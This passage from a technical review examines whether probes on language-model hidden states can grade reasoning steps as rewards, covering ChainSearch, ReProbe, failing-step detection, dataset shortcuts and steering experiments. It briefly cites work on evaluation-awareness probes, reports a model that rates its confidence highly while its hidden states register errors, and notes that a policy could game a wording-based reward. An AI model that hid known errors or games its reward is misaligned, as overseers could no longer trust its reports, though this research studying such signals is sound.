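Nwadike and colleagues' own experiment avoids the problems of memorisation and layer choice. They trained a three-million-parameter model from scratch on ChainSearch, a puzzle in which the model combines six numbers by arithmetic to reach a target and marks each time it backtracks. ChainSearch is one of the few tasks with exact labels for intermediate states, because a program can determine whether the target is still reachable from the current numbers. They trained linear probes throughout the network on 115,367 traces, with 16,114 held out for testing.

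AUROC for predicting whether the final expression was correct was above chance early in the trace and rose to about 0.94 by the end. The curve looked similar in every part of the network. Excluding traces with more than eight backtracks hardly changed it, so long searches don't explain the rise. The 0.94 is less impressive than it sounds, because by then the trace presumably shows whether the search has found the target. Still, the experiment shows that a linear probe can predict correctness on problems the model cannot have memorised from public data.

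### Scoring every step

A step reward also has to grade steps that contain no answer to the problem, such as the choice of a method. Ni and colleagues trained ReProbe to do this. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, write three solutions to each of 10,800 problems from PRM800K, with a limit of 256 tokens per solution. Either DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B itself then labelled the steps. By their description, the labelling model saw the correct final answer in both cases, so even the version they call self-supervised needs problems with known answers during training. They give the cost as $200 in the main text but put DeepSeek-R1's labels at more than $2,000 in the limitations section, so the cost is uncertain.

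Some versions of this grader don't use hidden states. In an early version of the paper, the graders were called UHeads and used attention weights (how strongly the model draws on each earlier token) and token probabilities. The later version compares two sets of inputs. One combines attention weights over the five preceding tokens with the model's scores for the most likely next tokens. The other consists of hidden states from all layers at every token of the step. The results below are for hidden states unless stated otherwise.

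Ni and colleagues use PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, to measure how well a grader finds wrong steps. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the grader flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises recall but usually lowers precision, and PR-AUC summarises this trade-off. A perfect grader scores 1, while a random one scores roughly the share of steps that are wrong, which differs greatly between datasets.

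The next table compares the two hidden-state probes with two process reward models. Skywork-PRM-1.5B is a small one, and the seven-billion-parameter model from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had the highest overall average of the eight tested. ProofNet contains undergraduate proofs, the next three datasets are planning tasks, and the last two are question-answering sets.

| Dataset | Random | Skywork 1.5B | Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 7B | Probe, R1 labels | Probe, own labels |
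|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.173 | 0.283 | 0.531 | 0.534 | 0.558 |
| GSM8K | 0.061 | 0.412 | 0.702 | 0.650 | 0.673 |
| ProofNet | 0.153 | 0.147 | 0.310 | 0.281 | 0.264 |
| Trips | 0.524 | 0.433 | 0.711 | 0.793 | 0.799 |
| Meetings | 0.588 | 0.532 | 0.757 | 0.817 | 0.819 |
| Calendar | 0.486 | 0.502 | 0.745 | 0.789 | 0.785 |
| StrategyQA | 0.116 | 0.254 | 0.334 | 0.344 | 0.381 |
| ScienceQA | 0.125 | 0.408 | 0.429 | 0.450 | 0.553 |

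On mathematics, the probes come close to the strongest process reward models and clearly beat the small one. On all three planning tasks, they beat every process reward model tested, although they were trained only on math problems. Results on question answering are mixed. Another process reward model, RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, beat both probes on StrategyQA with 0.390 and scored between them on ScienceQA with 0.518. Averaged over the five planning and question-answering datasets, the probe trained on Qwen3-8B's own labels scored 0.667, compared with 0.595 for the best process reward model. Uncertainty measures that need no training, such as the probability the model assigns to its own tokens, averaged at most 0.418 on these datasets.

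Ni and colleagues suggest that process reward models overfit to mathematics, while the probe picks up the model's own confidence. This is plausible, but the probe also had the simpler advantage of being trained on traces from Qwen3-8B, the same model it was tested on. The process reward models weren't trained for that model. The probe's advantage is legitimate when the aim is to reward a single policy, but it may shrink once training changes that policy.

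DeepSeek-R1 supplied the test labels, and outside PRM800K it matched human labels only about 90% of the time. On StrategyQA, R1 labeled just 12% of steps as wrong, so its labeling errors could be nearly as common as the reasoning errors the probe is supposed to find. A probe trained on R1's labels might also have learned R1's biases. But this can't be the main reason for the good results, because the probe trained on Qwen3-8B's own labels scored higher overall.

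The evidence is more mixed when the models reason in their built-in thinking mode. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, provided the training labels for these tests. With Qwen3-1.7B, the probe averaged 0.447 over all datasets, slightly above the best process reward model at 0.427. With Qwen3-32B, it averaged 0.585, below the 0.613 of the process reward model by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues. Most of that gap came from GSM8K, where the probe scored 0.535 and the process reward model 0.930. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the paper gives results only for the version of the probe that reads attention weights and token scores, which averaged 0.448, compared with 0.474 for the best process reward model. The paper's project page, *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Probing Internal States of Large Language Models* (2026), also lists a hidden-state probe for Phi-4, with an average of 0.497.

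These probes are also larger than linear probes. For Qwen3-8B, the project page of Ni and colleagues gives an overall PR-AUC of 0.604 for the step-level probe, 0.580 for a similar transformer that scores single tokens, and 0.509 for a linear probe on single tokens. The 0.604 matches the paper's result for Qwen3-8B's own labels, but the paper says this comparison used DeepSeek-R1's labels, for which its main result is 0.582. If 0.582 is the right figure, scoring whole steps has almost no benefit over scoring single tokens. The linear probe scores much lower than the step-level probe in either case, and its 0.509 would also be lower than the scores of several 7B process reward models.

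To see which tokens matter, Ni and colleagues replaced one token's features at a time with an average and recorded how much the step's score changed. The last token had the most influence in about 40% of steps and the first in 12.5%. This partly supports the common practice of reading only the end of a step, but in many steps the most influential token is elsewhere.

Probes and process reward models also seem to make different mistakes. Adding an attention-based probe's score to that of a process reward model raised PR-AUC from 0.586 to 0.613 on MATH and from 0.613 to 0.674 on GSM8K.

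### How early correctness becomes readable

A grader is most useful if it can recognise a bad step soon after the model takes it. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied how early this is possible. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve GSM8K problems in numbered steps and recorded the hidden states just before each step marker and just before the final-answer marker. They then used a linear probe on these states to predict whether the final answer would be correct.

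The probe's AUROC averaged 0.63 across layers when it used the change in hidden state between the first two step markers, by which point the model has written only one step. Adding the state before the third marker left the average at 0.63. At the end of the reasoning, when the probe used the state before the answer marker and the last change in hidden state, its AUROC averaged 0.83 and peaked at 0.87 at layer 29 of 32. AUROC therefore depended much more on the position in the trace than on the layer.

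Over three random seeds, Sun and colleagues' method scored 0.859 using the final hidden state alone and 0.853 when it also used the path through the hidden states. This difference is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so these runs don't support their claim that the path adds information beyond where it ends.

Length alone doesn't explain the late signal. The number of steps gave 0.65, and simple features of the model's next-token predictions, such as their entropy, gave 0.77. The probe still scored 0.847 when the data were balanced for length. But the state before the answer marker comes after the last step, which usually contains the final calculation. The probe is therefore mostly assessing a result the model has already written down, which can't help grade the steps that led to it.

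The low early scores don't necessarily mean the probe is poor. Suppose that after the first step, half of all prefixes have a continuation value of 0.6 and the other half 0.8. A perfect probe would output exactly these values, but its AUROC for predicting the final outcome would be only 0.62, because many traces from the better group fail and many from the worse group succeed. Such a probe could be a good potential in the sense of the shaping theorem, but AUROC alone can't distinguish it from a poor probe of an outcome that is easier to predict.

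Accuracy fell considerably when the problems or the response format changed. The probe with an AUROC of 0.87 on GSM8K scored 0.73 on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, and 0.64 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. When the model solved GSM8K problems without instructions about format, the probe's score fell to 0.60, lower than the 0.65 from counting steps in the original format. This happened even though the model and the kind of problem were the same and 64.5% of the responses still used numbered steps. Reinforcement learning also changes how a model writes, so a probe that stays frozen during training may also lose accuracy.

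Sun and colleagues found much better transfer for a probe that predicts the number of the current step. Its accuracy at the best layer stayed above 0.9 for nearly all pairs of the base, instruction-tuned and R1-distilled versions of Llama-3.1-8B. So the same linear probe can still read some of the information in hidden states after extensive fine-tuning. But they didn't test whether a correctness probe also transfers between these models. Ni and colleagues leave adapting their probes to fine-tuned versions of the same model for future work.

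### Comparing held-out scores

These results range from 0.53 on MATH for one of Ni and colleagues' probes to 0.94 for ChainSearch, but their order means very little.

PR-AUC depends heavily on how common wrong steps are. If a probe flags 80% of the wrong steps and 10% of the correct ones, and half of all steps are wrong, then 89% of the steps it flags are actually wrong. If only 6% of steps are wrong, as on GSM8K, that share falls to 34%, although the probe separates the two kinds of step equally well. In the table above, the probe with its own labels has a higher PR-AUC on Trips (0.799) than on GSM8K (0.673), but it improves more over the random baseline on GSM8K, where it covers 65% of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score, compared with 58% on Trips.

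AUROC doesn't depend on class shares in this way, but it does depend on the label. An answer already in the trace is either right or wrong, so a good enough probe could in principle score 1. The outcome of an unfinished attempt may still be open, and then even a probe that gave the exact probability of success would score lower. The 0.84 that Zhang, Chen and colleagues report for written answers on MATH and the 0.63 from early steps on GSM8K therefore measure different things, and neither measures whether an individual step was valid.

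The studies show that hidden states contain usable information about correctness on problems the probe hasn't seen, as long as the model and the style of the text stay the same. Sun and colleagues found that this includes information that length and the model's next-token probabilities don't provide. The information gets stronger towards the end of a trace, and on Qwen3-8B a small probe can use it to compete with process reward models hundreds of times its size.

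Policy training, however, often needs to compare attempts at the same problem, and these scores don't isolate that comparison. Sun and colleagues recorded one trace per problem, so every pair in their AUROC compares attempts at two different problems. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, and Ni and colleagues, also pool answers or steps across problems. The scores may therefore partly measure problem difficulty, which cancels out when training subtracts the group average. Guo and colleagues' selection tests are closer to what training needs because the probe chooses among attempts at the same problem.

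## Whether a probe finds the step that went wrong

A probe that ranks whole traces well can still be useless for rewarding steps, because its scores must also change at the right places within a trace, especially at the step where it went wrong. Subhnil and colleagues tested this most directly. They sampled continuations at many points in each wrong trace to find where it became unrecoverable, then checked whether probes could identify the same step from the hidden states.

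### Three kinds of wrong trace

The test used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. About nine tenths came from DeepMath-103K, a large set of difficult questions with checkable answers, and the rest came from the two hardest levels of MATH. Each model attempted nearly every problem four times, producing 144,000 traces. Qwen3-4B got 28,699 of them wrong, and Qwen3-8B got 24,871 wrong.

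Subhnil and colleagues cut each wrong trace after Steps 0, 1 and 2 and after every second step from there on, where Step 0 is the problem before any reasoning. They sampled eight continuations from each cut, and sixteen from some. The share of correct endings, called the rollout rate, estimates the continuation value V(t) of the prefix ending at Step t. The best reachable value is then the highest continuation value at that step or any later one, up to the last step T:

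V*(t) = max{V(t), V(t+1), …, V(T)}

V* cannot rise along a trace. The failing step is the first at which V* is 0.1 or less. From that step on, every cut produced no successes when eight continuations were sampled, or at most one when sixteen were sampled.

Suppose that eight continuations from every step of a short trace gave these rates:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
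| Rollout rate | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Best reachable value | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The failing step is Step 6. All eight continuations from Step 4 failed, but two of eight from Step 5 succeeded, so recovery was still possible after Step 4. A simpler rule that selects the first step with the lowest success rate would select Step 4. On real traces with a failing step, the two rules selected the same step in only 15% of cases for the 4B model and 13% for the 8B model.

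If V* is 0.1 or less at Step 0, the trace shows a capability gap, because the model had almost no chance of a correct answer from any cut. If V* falls that low only later, one step ruined a trace that could have succeeded. If V* stays above 0.1 to the end, the trace is a near miss, and a different continuation from its last steps might well have been right.

Some of Qwen3's "capability gaps" may be problems that needed more tokens. Each continuation stopped at 4,096 tokens, although the original traces could run to about 16,000. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, measured the effect of such limits on two other small models, leaving out problems they solved readily with little text. Ministral-3 3B solved none of the remaining problems from scratch with 1,024 tokens and 79% of them with 8,192, while Gemma-4 E4B stayed at 10–12% throughout.

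### Wrong traces with high scores

The study's main probe, the confidence probe, is a transformer with 15 to 17 million parameters. It reads layers 23 and 24 at one position in each step and is trained with each trace's final label copied to all its steps. On held-out problems, its score at the last step separated correct from wrong traces with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models.

Subhnil and colleagues compared the probe with a text baseline, a classifier made of many small decision trees that uses no hidden states. Its eleven inputs include how often sentences check or retract earlier work, where the final answer appears, and the number of sentences. This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.78 at 4B and 0.77 at 8B. The probe's lead of about 0.035 is real, but smaller than the 0.05 minimum they had set in advance. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the baseline's AUROC by about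 0.04, so the two complement each other a little.

The next table shows each kind's share of the wrong traces and how often the confidence probe gave that kind a final score of at least 0.5 (a "miss").

| Kind of wrong trace | Share, 4B | Share, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Ruined by one step | 39% | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 5% | 9% | 49% | 47% |

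These rates make the probe look worse than it is, because about 83% of the 8B model's traces were correct, and a well-calibrated probe would therefore score most traces above 0.5 and go below that only on strong evidence. A reward depends more on how the probe ranks traces, but the ranking was also poor: at 8B, a random ruined trace had a 0.76 probability of getting a higher final score than a random near miss. Accurate estimates of continuation value would always rank the near miss higher, because its value is still above 0.1 at its last cut and a ruined trace's is not.

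One possible explanation is that the probe detects how settled the model's answer is. In a near miss, different continuations lead to different answers, and the hidden states may reflect that variation. In a ruined trace, the model may have settled on one wrong answer. This explanation is untested, but Subhnil and colleagues did control for trace length, answer position, difficulty and the best reachable value at Step 0. With these held constant, the probe still missed ruined traces 12.5 percentage points more often than near misses at 8B. At 4B the gap was only 3.7 points.

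Another probe read the same hidden states but, on wrong traces, learned from the rollout rates instead of the final label. It reversed the order, correctly favoring near misses over ruined traces. At 8B, it scored a random ruined trace above a random near miss with probability 0.40. The different labels probably explain much of the reversal, although this probe also weighted steps differently, trained for a different length of time and let every step draw on later ones. Using it as a reward would improve the order, but rollout labels require sampling, and this probe was slightly worse at telling correct traces from wrong ones (AUROC lower by about 0.025).

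The confidence probe's miss rates and training labels don't separate capability gaps from ruined traces. Subhnil and colleagues had more success with a classifier that reads transcoder activations, which re-encode what the model computes at each layer in a much wider, mostly zero form. At 8B, it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.72, against 0.67 for the best baseline without internal signals. The same classifier scored 0.65 on ordinary hidden states, below that baseline.

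### A guess from the length of the trace

Failing steps tend to come late, with the median 70% of the way through a trace at 4B and 75% at 8B. This suggests a very simple competitor, the length rule. For a trace of L steps it guesses

failing step = round(f · (L − 1))

where f is a single number fitted on other problems. With f = 0.75, the guess for a 21-step trace is Step 15. Subhnil and colleagues counted a guess as a hit if it fell within two steps of the failing step. The table compares several probes with the length rule on the same ruined traces.

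| Method | Model | Hits | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained to point to the failing step | 4B | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Probe trained on rollout rates | 4B | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Largest drop in the score of a probe trained on final labels | 4B | 30.4% | 48.1% |
| Probe trained on rollout rates | 8B | 42.9% | 50.3% |

Although the pointing probe was trained on 8,971 ruined traces with known failing steps and used the whole trace to pick a step, it didn't beat the length rule in any of ten training runs. The difference is well within the margin of error. The probe wasn't merely reproducing the rule, since on roughly a third of the traces only one of the two found the failing step. Averaging five such probes gave a lead over the rule of 2.6 percentage points under one weighting of the training loss and 1.7 under another, and only the first was distinguishable from zero.

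The third row of the table matters most for step rewards, because a reward equal to the change in score penalizes the step with the largest drop most heavily. That drop was near the failing step in only 30% of cases. The true figure may be lower, because some of these traces may have been in the probe's training data. The confidence probe's scores were hardly more informative. For the 8B model, its score at the failing step was on average 0.005 lower than at other steps in similar positions, and for the 4B model there was no detectable difference.

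However, even perfect value estimates wouldn't always pass this test. In the example trace above, the largest fall in the rollout rate comes at Step 4, two steps before the failing step. In the real traces too, the best reachable value is usually low just before the failing step, so much of the fall in value has often happened earlier. A reward that penalised the earlier fall would be working as intended.

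### The first wrong step as the target

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, looked for the first step that is wrong in itself, whether or not the model could have recovered from it. Their usable probe is a recurrent network that reads the hidden states of all steps in both directions. On ProcessBench, it identified the first error in 34.4% of cases, compared with 24.4% for a linear probe. A method based on the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which requires no hidden states, identified it in 46.3%.

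That comparison slightly understates how well the probes work. Perplexity, a related measure of how unlikely the text is under the model, scored 43.2% on the same test, but its AUROC for telling right steps from wrong ones was 0.51, barely better than chance. It presumably scored that well only because "no error" is often the right answer. The recurrent probe has a clearly higher AUROC (0.75) than the linear probe (0.68) or entropy (0.57).

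On PRM800K, Alvarez and Baheri's recurrent probe found the first error 92.9% of the time, but this figure may overstate its ability. Lightman and colleagues' annotators labelled the dataset's steps only up to the first wrong one. If the test traces also ended there, a probe that reads the whole trace could locate the error from where the text stops. Alvarez and Baheri did not compare their probes with a rule based only on length, which would have shown whether length could explain the result. When they left PRM800K out of the training data, first-error accuracy on it fell to 9.7%. Probes trained on one model's hidden states and tested on another's reached an AUROC of at most 0.59, compared with about 0.94 on the model they were trained on.

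### What the prefix leaves open

The definition of the failing step also makes it hard to detect, because V* depends on steps the model hasn't written yet. Suppose a prefix has a continuation value of 0.05, where nine of ten possible next steps lead to dead ends and the tenth contains an insight that raises the value to 0.5. If the trace takes one of the nine, V* at the prefix is 0.05 and the trace is already ruined. If it takes the tenth and goes wrong later, V* at the same prefix is at least 0.5 and the failing step comes afterwards. A probe that reads only the prefix receives identical hidden states in both cases, so it produces the same output.

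Subhnil and colleagues prove the general version. A function of the prefix can return V* exactly only if the prefix already determines it, which they write as

Var(V*(t) | prefix) = 0

If the variance is positive, the output that minimizes squared error is the average of V* over the possible continuations of the trace. Better labels or a larger probe can't remove the remaining error.

The proof doesn't explain why the pointing probe failed, because that probe read the completed trace, and the continuation values along a completed trace determine the failing step. It is the step after the last one with a value above 0.1. Subhnil and colleagues also didn't measure the variance, so the size of the obstacle is unknown.

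A rollout is usually complete before anyone scores it, so a reward could also use a probe that reads the whole trace. But each step's score would then depend on later steps, and two attempts at the same problem could have different scores at Step 0. Potential-based shaping would then lose its guarantee, which relies on all attempts at a problem starting with the same score.

### Estimating the value instead

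A reward based on changes in score requires the continuation value, not the location of the failing step. That value depends only on the prefix and the policy, so the proof above doesn't rule out such a reward. Subhnil and colleagues trained a value probe on the rollout rates of wrong traces that had been solvable at some point. Its mean absolute error per step was 0.123 at 4B and 0.126 at 8B. Predicting zero for every step gave smaller errors, 0.104 and 0.109.

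This is weaker evidence against the probe than it sounds, because absolute error is a poor measure when most rates are low. Suppose the true value of a prefix is 0.05 and the label is the fraction of eight independent continuations that succeed. All eight will fail with probability 0.66. Predicting zero has an average error of 0.05, while predicting 0.05 has an average error of 0.066, so a perfect probe would score worse than one that always predicts zero. Squared error doesn't have this flaw.

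Even so, the value probe's errors are worryingly large. Always predicting zero would give an average error equal to the average rollout rate, so the probe's typical error is larger than the typical value. A step reward is the difference between two of the probe's estimates, and errors of this size would hide most real changes unless neighbouring errors cancel. The probe does better at the coarser task of separating near misses from ruined traces, with an AUROC of 0.91 at the last cut, but those two groups are defined by the probe's own training labels at that cut.

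A good deal of the error comes from the labels. When a prefix's true value is near 0.1, the success rate measured from rollouts has a standard deviation of about 0.10 with eight continuations and 0.07 with sixteen. Bulut took 148 prefixes from which one, two or three of four continuations had succeeded and sampled four more from each. Of the eight continuations, two or fewer succeeded for 55 prefixes, three to five for another 55, and six or more for 38. Four continuations are evidently too few to estimate a prefix's value, but many prefixes also have values that really are intermediate, which a "correct" or "incorrect" label does not record.

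A cap on continuation length adds a bias that more sampling wouldn't remove. A late prefix leaves less work than an early one, so the rollout rate can rise merely because the rest of the solution now fits within the cap. Bulut saw this in Ministral-3, which appeared to have breakthroughs in the middle of its traces when continuations were limited to 1,024 reasoning tokens. With a limit of 4,096, it solved the same problems from the first 16 tokens of those traces. A probe trained on such labels would partly reward the policy for getting closer to the end of its solution.

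Subhnil and colleagues also report a fault in their data. They extracted hidden states in padded batches without correcting the positions, so each reading came from up to 512 tokens before the end of its step. Steps can be as short as 400 tokens, and in about half of the traces the reading for the last step came from an earlier step. They did not rerun the experiments with the correct positions. They suspect noisy labels did more harm, and two of their rollout collections assigned different kinds to 84 of 815 shared traces. But misplaced readings could easily hide a signal that appears only where a step ends.

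Subhnil and colleagues chose layers 23 and 24 because those layers best predicted the final answer, but other layers might locate errors better. All of their traces are Qwen3's attempts at hard mathematics. Their negative result is therefore good evidence against using probes like these to find the step that went wrong, but only weak evidence that the hidden states lack that information.

### Format, difficulty and wording

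The length rule is one example of a shortcut that makes a probe seem to detect more than it does. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example from a different prediction task in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They trained linear probes on Qwen3-14B to recognise three types of reasoning, each represented by its own dataset, and reached 100% accuracy. After they removed everything that the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length could predict linearly, accuracy fell to 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for chance.

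Each type of reasoning had exactly one dataset, so removing information about the dataset also removes information about the type. The score would therefore fall even if the hidden states did encode the type of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed real signal. Their experiment does show that the original 100% was no evidence that the probe did more than recognise datasets.

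Correctness probes can make the same mistake when their training data come from several sources. Qwen3-14B correctly answered 73.2%, 93.6% and 91.2% of the questions in the three datasets. A probe that recognised only the dataset and gave every answer that dataset's accuracy as its score would have an AUROC of 0.69 for correctness. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes a remedy for probes that predict whether a prompt belongs to a test. The examples are matched in length and every format appears in both classes, so format no longer predicts the label.

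Difficulty is harder to remove, and it can predict success well on its own. In a public set of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 attempts at 91,573 problems, Bulut scored each attempt by how often the other attempts at the same problem succeeded. This score uses nothing from the attempt itself, yet its AUROC was 0.873, higher than the confidence probe's 0.81 on Qwen3.

Bulut then re-examined the claim in David's *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) that a probe can predict the outcome with an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. Bulut closely reconstructed the probe on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, and it scored 0.849 across problems. When comparing attempts at the same problem, the same probe scored 0.496, which is chance, and it stayed at chance at every position tested up to 512 tokens. A new probe, trained after subtracting each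 problem's average hidden state, reached 0.556 at 32 tokens and scored lower at later positions. The signal was strong in only three of 22 problems, and in two of those the failed attempts had answered early with little reasoning.

With such a probe, a policy trained on differences within a group would learn almost nothing from the first few hundred tokens. Bulut didn't test positions right after an intermediate answer, where Zhang, Chen and colleagues placed their probes, but predicts that their results would also shrink considerably under the same control. In the Qwen3 study, removing trace length, difficulty, problem source and two features of the answer lowered the confidence probe's AUROC to 0.73 at 4B and 0.72 at 8B. However, the study took its difficulty ratings from the datasets, and these can differ from how hard a problem is for the model being probed.

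*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made the comparison within questions for models that pass each token through the same layers repeatedly. In 237 pairs of one correct and one incorrect attempt at the same question, a hidden-state probe ranked the correct attempt higher 71% of the time, so it had some information beyond the question's difficulty. But a simple classifier that only weighted the words in the same 48 tokens ranked the correct attempt higher 76% of the time. A reward can rely on wording, but wording is also what a policy can most easily change without solving more problems.

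## Steering experiments: whether the model uses the correctness signal

A probe can predict correctness from hidden states even if the model makes no use of that information. Researchers test for use by steering, which means changing the hidden states while the model writes and checking whether its behaviour changes. In the simplest form, they choose a vector v and add a multiple of it at one layer:

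h′ = h + a·v

The strength a sets how much of v is added to h, and later layers compute from the result, h′ = h + av, instead of h. If v is the weight vector w of a linear probe, a positive a always raises the probe's score, because w·h′ = w·h + a(w·w), but it may not raise the model's accuracy.

Training on a probe's scores helps only if higher scores go with more correct answers. Steering raises the scores directly, so it seems to be a way to test this before training, using little compute.

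Adding any large vector can disturb a model, so steering results need to be compared with those from random vectors of the same size. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steers an open model towards or away from one category of story event. Random vectors lowered that category's share by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the strengths tested. At the lower of these strengths, the probe's direction still raised the share by 23.7 points or lowered it by 17.8 points relative to the random baseline.

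### Steering in ChainSearch

Nwadike and colleagues built ChainSearch, the arithmetic puzzle described earlier, largely to test steering for correctness. Their three-million-parameter model solves 71% of the problems, so steering has many failures to repair. Each position in a trace has two labels. The first is reachability, which records whether the current numbers can still produce the target without backtracking. Suppose the target is 400 and only 4 and 100 are left. The target is reachable as 4 × 100, but it becomes unreachable if the model adds them to get 104. If the model then writes BACK, it restores the earlier numbers and the label returns to "reachable". The second label records whether the final answer is correct and is the same at every position. The AUROC of about 0.94 at the end of the trace is for this second label.

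The paper's illustration wrongly labels 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 as a dead end for the target 425, since 450 − (50 ÷ 10 × 3 + 10) = 425. An exhaustive search would find this solution, so the labels in the experiment may well be right.

The two labels only partly agree. In the attention heads (the components that bring in information from earlier tokens), the directions that separate the two classes had a cosine similarity of around 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Some difference is expected because the model can fail from a reachable state and can backtrack out of an unreachable one. Used as a step reward, a probe trained on copied final answers therefore partly measures something other than whether the last step was good.

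Nwadike and colleagues built steering vectors in three ways:

- the weight vector of a linear probe;
- the mean hidden state of correct cases minus the mean of incorrect ones;
- a vector they optimised directly, with the model frozen, to make a correct final expression more probable.

The researchers chose the settings on validation problems, then had the model solve each test problem with and without steering. These are three of the results for attention heads, each on 256 problems. No setting in that comparison corrected more than five wrong answers.

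| Vector | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 5 | 4 |
| Direct optimisation | 5 | 3 |
| Probe, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

Without steering, the model would fail on about 74 of 256 problems, and even the best settings repaired very few of these. Steering with the mean difference gave a net gain of 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +3, which rules out a large improvement but not a small one. Steering in other parts of the network did no better, and steering at more points in the trace changed more answers, mostly for the worse. Steering also didn't consistently increase the share of next states from which the target was reachable.

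The steering experiments included controls with randomly chosen heads and reversed signs, but none with random directions. This omission matters less than it would for a positive result, because steering produced no gain to explain. Testing each steering strength on only 16 validation problems is a more serious weakness, because the search could easily have missed a good setting.

The failure of direct optimisation is weaker evidence than it looks. Although the vector was trained for correct answers, the training kept the model's original trace fixed and rewarded only the right expression at the end, even where the search had never found a solution. This setup could not train the vector to improve the search.

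Accuracy is also a flawed test of whether the model uses the signal. A model that uses it might backtrack when its hidden states indicate a dead end. Steering those states towards "reachable" would then make it continue down the dead end, and accuracy would fall because the model uses the signal. Steering changed how often the model backtracked, but without a consistent pattern.

### Hidden error awareness

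Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with much larger models in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained a linear probe on 100 MATH problems to predict from the last token's hidden state whether a trace was wrong. On 200 other problems, the probe's AUROC for Qwen2.5-3B was 0.95. Its AUROC after only the first step was 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that weighted the words of that step. When they asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, its ratings averaged 4.55 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones. They concluded that the model detects errors it doesn't report.

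Their steering method used the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1 and written ŵ, which points towards "wrong":

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

The 3B model's accuracy rose from 53% to 55–56% at moderate steering strengths and fell to 47% at the strongest, α = 8. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 60% to 64% at α = 8. With 200 problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so these changes could all be noise.

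The formula is also an odd test of the idea, because it doesn't push every state towards "correct". Setting α = 1 reduces the component along ŵ to zero, and larger values reverse its sign. At α = 8, a component of +2 becomes −14, but a component of −2 becomes +14, which is strongly towards "wrong". This may cause some of the damage at high strength.

Yuan and colleagues call activation patching their strongest causal test. They took hidden states from a correct trace and blended them into a new attempt at the same problem. An equal blend reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 0%, while replacing the states completely left it at 35%. This shows that the model can't work with a mixture of two traces. But a whole hidden state contains far more information than correctness, so the result is weak evidence about the probe's direction. Subtracting that direction raised the 7B model's accuracy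 from 33% to 47% on these problems. The percentages fit a test of 15 problems, which would make the gain two problems.

The result that matters most for rewards comes from a selection test rather than a steering experiment. Yuan and colleagues used the probe to choose among 12 attempts at each problem. For the 3B model, its choices were right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice, 75% for the most common answer and 88% for a perfect selector. For the 7B model, the probe's choices were right 70% of the time, compared with 72% for a random choice.

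On problems with both correct and wrong attempts, the probe's average scores for correct and wrong attempts differed by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations across four models. If the scores are roughly normal, that corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.69, well below the probe's 0.95. Much of the 0.95 probably reflects differences between problems rather than between attempts at the same problem. Some of it may also come from traces cut off by a 512-token limit, since those would end without an answer and count as wrong.

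### Directions that predict and directions that steer

One reason for failures like these is that the best direction for a probe is often a poor one for steering. Suppose entry A of the hidden state is higher by 1 on average in correct attempts than in incorrect ones, entry B has the same average in both, and the same random noise is added to A and B. The best probe computes A − B, because the subtraction cancels the noise. Steering along the probe's weights raises A and lowers B, even though B is no lower on average in correct attempts. Steering along the difference between the mean hidden states of correct and incorrect attempts raises only A.

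In general, the best linear probe for normally distributed classes with equal spread is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference and Σ is the covariance within each class. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between these two in three models. To keep the comparison fair, they matched the pushes by how much each changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, but for truthfulness they steered only 21–64% as strongly as the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, although part of that result came from using different texts for probing and steering.

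*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) instead tried to repair the probes by restricting them to directions with a large effect on later computation. The median improvement in steering ranged from 17% to 118% across models, while classification accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. So a probe can rely on parts of the hidden state that have little influence on what the model does next.

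But a poor choice of direction can't fully explain why steering for correctness failed, because Nwadike and colleagues' mean difference failed too. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports seven ways of choosing the direction, including a probe's weights, the mean difference and three small trained networks. None consistently raised success. One network, trained by reinforcement learning, raised its reward during training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 new tasks. These samples are small, so modest gains could have been missed.

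### Interventions that change behaviour

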